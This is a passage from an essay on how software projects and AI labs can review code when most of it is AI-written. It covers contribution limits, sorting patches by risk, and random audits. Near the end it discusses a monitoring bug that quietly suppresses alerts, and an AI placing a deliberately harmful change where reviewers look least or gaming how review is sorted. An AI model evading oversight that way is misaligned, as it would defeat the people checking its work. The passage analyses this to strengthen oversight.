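The cost model assumes that whoever reviews the patch also saves the time it would have taken to write, which is often false in open source. A stranger spends a minute on a prompt, and a maintainer who never asked for the change spends the 15 minutes reviewing it. If nobody needed the change, the review wastes the maintainer's time, however good the code is.

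Apache DataFusion, the query engine that Lamb helps maintain, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. At 15 minutes each, reading 500 would take 125 hours, and most maintainers have other jobs. Lamb reports that one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and that the number of people submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. The project's automatic tests were also delayed, on some days taking over seven hours to start.

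Lamb used to feel that anyone who took the trouble to write a patch was owed a proper review. That made sense when the effort of writing one showed that the author cared about the project. Once most new patches came from short prompts, a patch was no longer a sign of that care, and Lamb describes trying to keep giving every patch a proper review as "deeply demotivating".

The maintainers changed several rules:

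- Contributors who can't merge code themselves may have only three pull requests open at once, not counting drafts.
- An agent may open a pull request only if a person meaningfully supervises it.
- A script identifies people who submit large numbers of patches, and maintainers close their pull requests quickly if they ignore comments or answer with unedited AI output.
- Most tests on a contributor's patch now run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance.

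The last rule clearly worked, since tests in the main project start within minutes again. The effect of the others is harder to see. The number of open pull requests was still climbing when Lamb wrote in December, though it might have climbed faster without those rules. A limit per person also can't do much when the number of contributors keeps growing, since 167 people with three pull requests each would fill a queue of 500.

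Lamb's habit of asking for changes even on approved patches takes time at first, but the resulting code can be far easier to check. One pull request had more than 1,200 lines of changes in its first version and 191 in the merged version. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than three hours to read the first version and about half an hour to read the merged one.

### Sorting patches by risk

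If a project can't read every patch closely, it can start with those where a fault would do the most harm. The table of checking times shows that when 23% of patches are defective, it's worth spending 28 minutes on a patch where a fault would lose the project 100 hours, and no time on one where it would lose half an hour.

Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions, database structure and interfaces that several teams share should go to an engineer who owns that part of the code. Most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company also counts the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review can no longer skip review until their record improves.

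The best evidence for sorting changes by risk is Meta's experience with RADAR, but Meta is a large company that counts the incidents its changes cause. Other teams may find it harder to identify safe changes, since 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Some dangerous changes also look harmless, such as the one that took down sketch.dev. It moved code from one file to another and introduced a one-word mistake, and many teams would have rated it low-risk.

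### Smaller patches and evidence from the author

Apache DataFusion asks contributors to split patches of 500 lines or more, because its reviewers have trouble finding uninterrupted time for large ones. The older research on attention supports this, but it studied human-written code, and I know of no experiment that split AI-written patches and counted the faults that reviewers found. Splitting doesn't reduce the total amount of reading, and it can hide the overall design, as it did with DataFusion's subquery patches. For larger designs, the project suggests also opening a draft pull request that shows how the pieces fit together.

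Removing unnecessary code is better than splitting it, and so is hiding material that reviewers don't need to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool Meta built to write patches in response to review comments. In a randomised trial, reviewers who could see these patches spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. The patches were meant for the code's author, but reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. When Meta hid the patches from reviewers behind a link they could open, a second trial found no slowdown.

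Projects can also require more proof from authors. DataFusion generally asks for benchmark results with any patch meant to make the program faster. A draft of its AI policy said that authors should understand the main ideas in their patches well enough to defend them, and should point out whatever they don't know. Authors who have to do this will submit fewer patches, so reviewers will have less to read.

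In Lijo's model, good evidence helps by making defects faster to find. If a failing test or a clear before-and-after example halves the average time to find a defect from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for our 23% agent falls from 16.5 minutes to 10, and the share of patches with an escaped defect also halves. A better agent reduced only the checking time. Nobody has tested this prediction on code review. The evidence also has to be easy to reproduce, since *Merged, Not Measured* found that over half of the rejected patches it re-ran gave none of their claimed benefit.

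### Reading a random sample

A team can also merge most patches without close reading and carefully audit a few at random. Auditing one patch in ten will find at most a tenth of the faults, so it is a poor way to catch individual bugs. But the team can use the results to estimate how often its process fails, and so judge whether it is safe to keep reading so few patches closely.

Showing that a defect rate is low takes many audits. After n audits without a single defect, a team can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. If a defect takes ten hours to repair, Lijo's reviewer should stop checking only when fewer than 0.85% of patches are defective. Showing this takes 352 clean audits in a row. If the auditors notice only half of the defects, those audits show only that the rate is below about 1.7%.

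The advantage of sampling is that the number of audits doesn't grow with the amount of code. A company needs the same 352 whether it merges 5,000 patches a year or 500,000. But it needs a new set for each kind of work and probably for each new model, and models now change every few months. I found no study of a software team that used sampling this way, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic.

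### When AI writes most of a laboratory's code

AI companies face this problem with the code they use to build and test AI itself. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, as The Decoder reports, and in the second quarter of 2026 the company's developers produced eight times as much code each as they had before coding agents. Anthropic says this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. It also said that Claude's code had been somewhat worse than its employees' code in late 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but only by assuming that a line of code is as good as it used to be. (Others at METR disagree with the calculation.)

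An eightfold increase in code output is enough to make a policy of reading everything impractical. A developer who used to produce 100 lines a day now produces 800, which Depierre estimates is the most one person can properly review in a day. If output doubled again, each developer would have to spend four hours a day reading code closely, which few people can do well.

Even if reviewers could keep up, the number of escaped defects would grow with the number of patches unless the share of defective patches fell. If 0.85% of patches have an escaped defect, that is 8 or 9 in 1,000 patches and 68 in 8,000. To keep that number from rising, the laboratory would have to cut the share to an eighth of what it was.

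Tests are a weak safeguard for the code that oversight depends on, though people will be tempted to let them decide because a computer can run them on every patch. For example, an agent might rewrite a program that scans a model's activity logs and alerts a person to anything suspicious. The new version skips any log entry with a missing field, but it passes its tests because they all use complete entries. A customer would complain if a shop's page count were wrong, but the only symptom of this bug is a drop in alerts, which makes things look safer than they are.

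*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over review entirely, because requiring people to approve every AI-written change slows everything down and gives only the appearance of assurance. The concern about assurance is fair, since an approval means very little if the reviewer has five minutes for an 800-line patch. AI review can also keep up as agents write more code, and Anthropic now has an AI reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. But the best AI reviewers still miss many of the bugs that people have missed, and different models tend to miss the same bugs. A laboratory that uses its own model to check that model's work also has to assume that the model is trustworthy, which is part of what the oversight was supposed to establish.

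I think it's better to keep human review but be much more selective about where to use it. In a laboratory, I would start with the tests and graders, the monitoring, the code that controls what agents are allowed to do, and the AI reviewer's instructions, because these determine what everyone else gets to see. They are a small part of the code, and a fault in them can hide faults everywhere else. The rest could get tests, AI review and random audits.

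Random audits also help catch deliberately harmful changes, which the cost model leaves out because it treats faults as accidents. An AI that was trying to get a harmful change past its reviewers would put it where they looked least. Sorting patches by risk doesn't prevent this if the AI can work out how the sorting is done, whereas a random audit gives every patch some chance of a careful reading. If people audit 5% of patches and always recognise a harmful change, a single harmful patch still has a 95% chance of getting through unread.

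Companies will also face strong pressure to review less. Woodruff reports a simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output grows 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. A company can speed up reviews by making patches easier to understand or by telling people to approve them sooner. The average time to approval falls in both cases, so the company can distinguish them only by counting the defects that get past review.

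Hiring more reviewers may not help much, because new reviewers don't know the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from people who were already familiar with the changed part of the code. Most of them presumably learned it by working on it. One Anthropic employee told the company that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Nobody seems to have measured how long people keep understanding code if they only review it.
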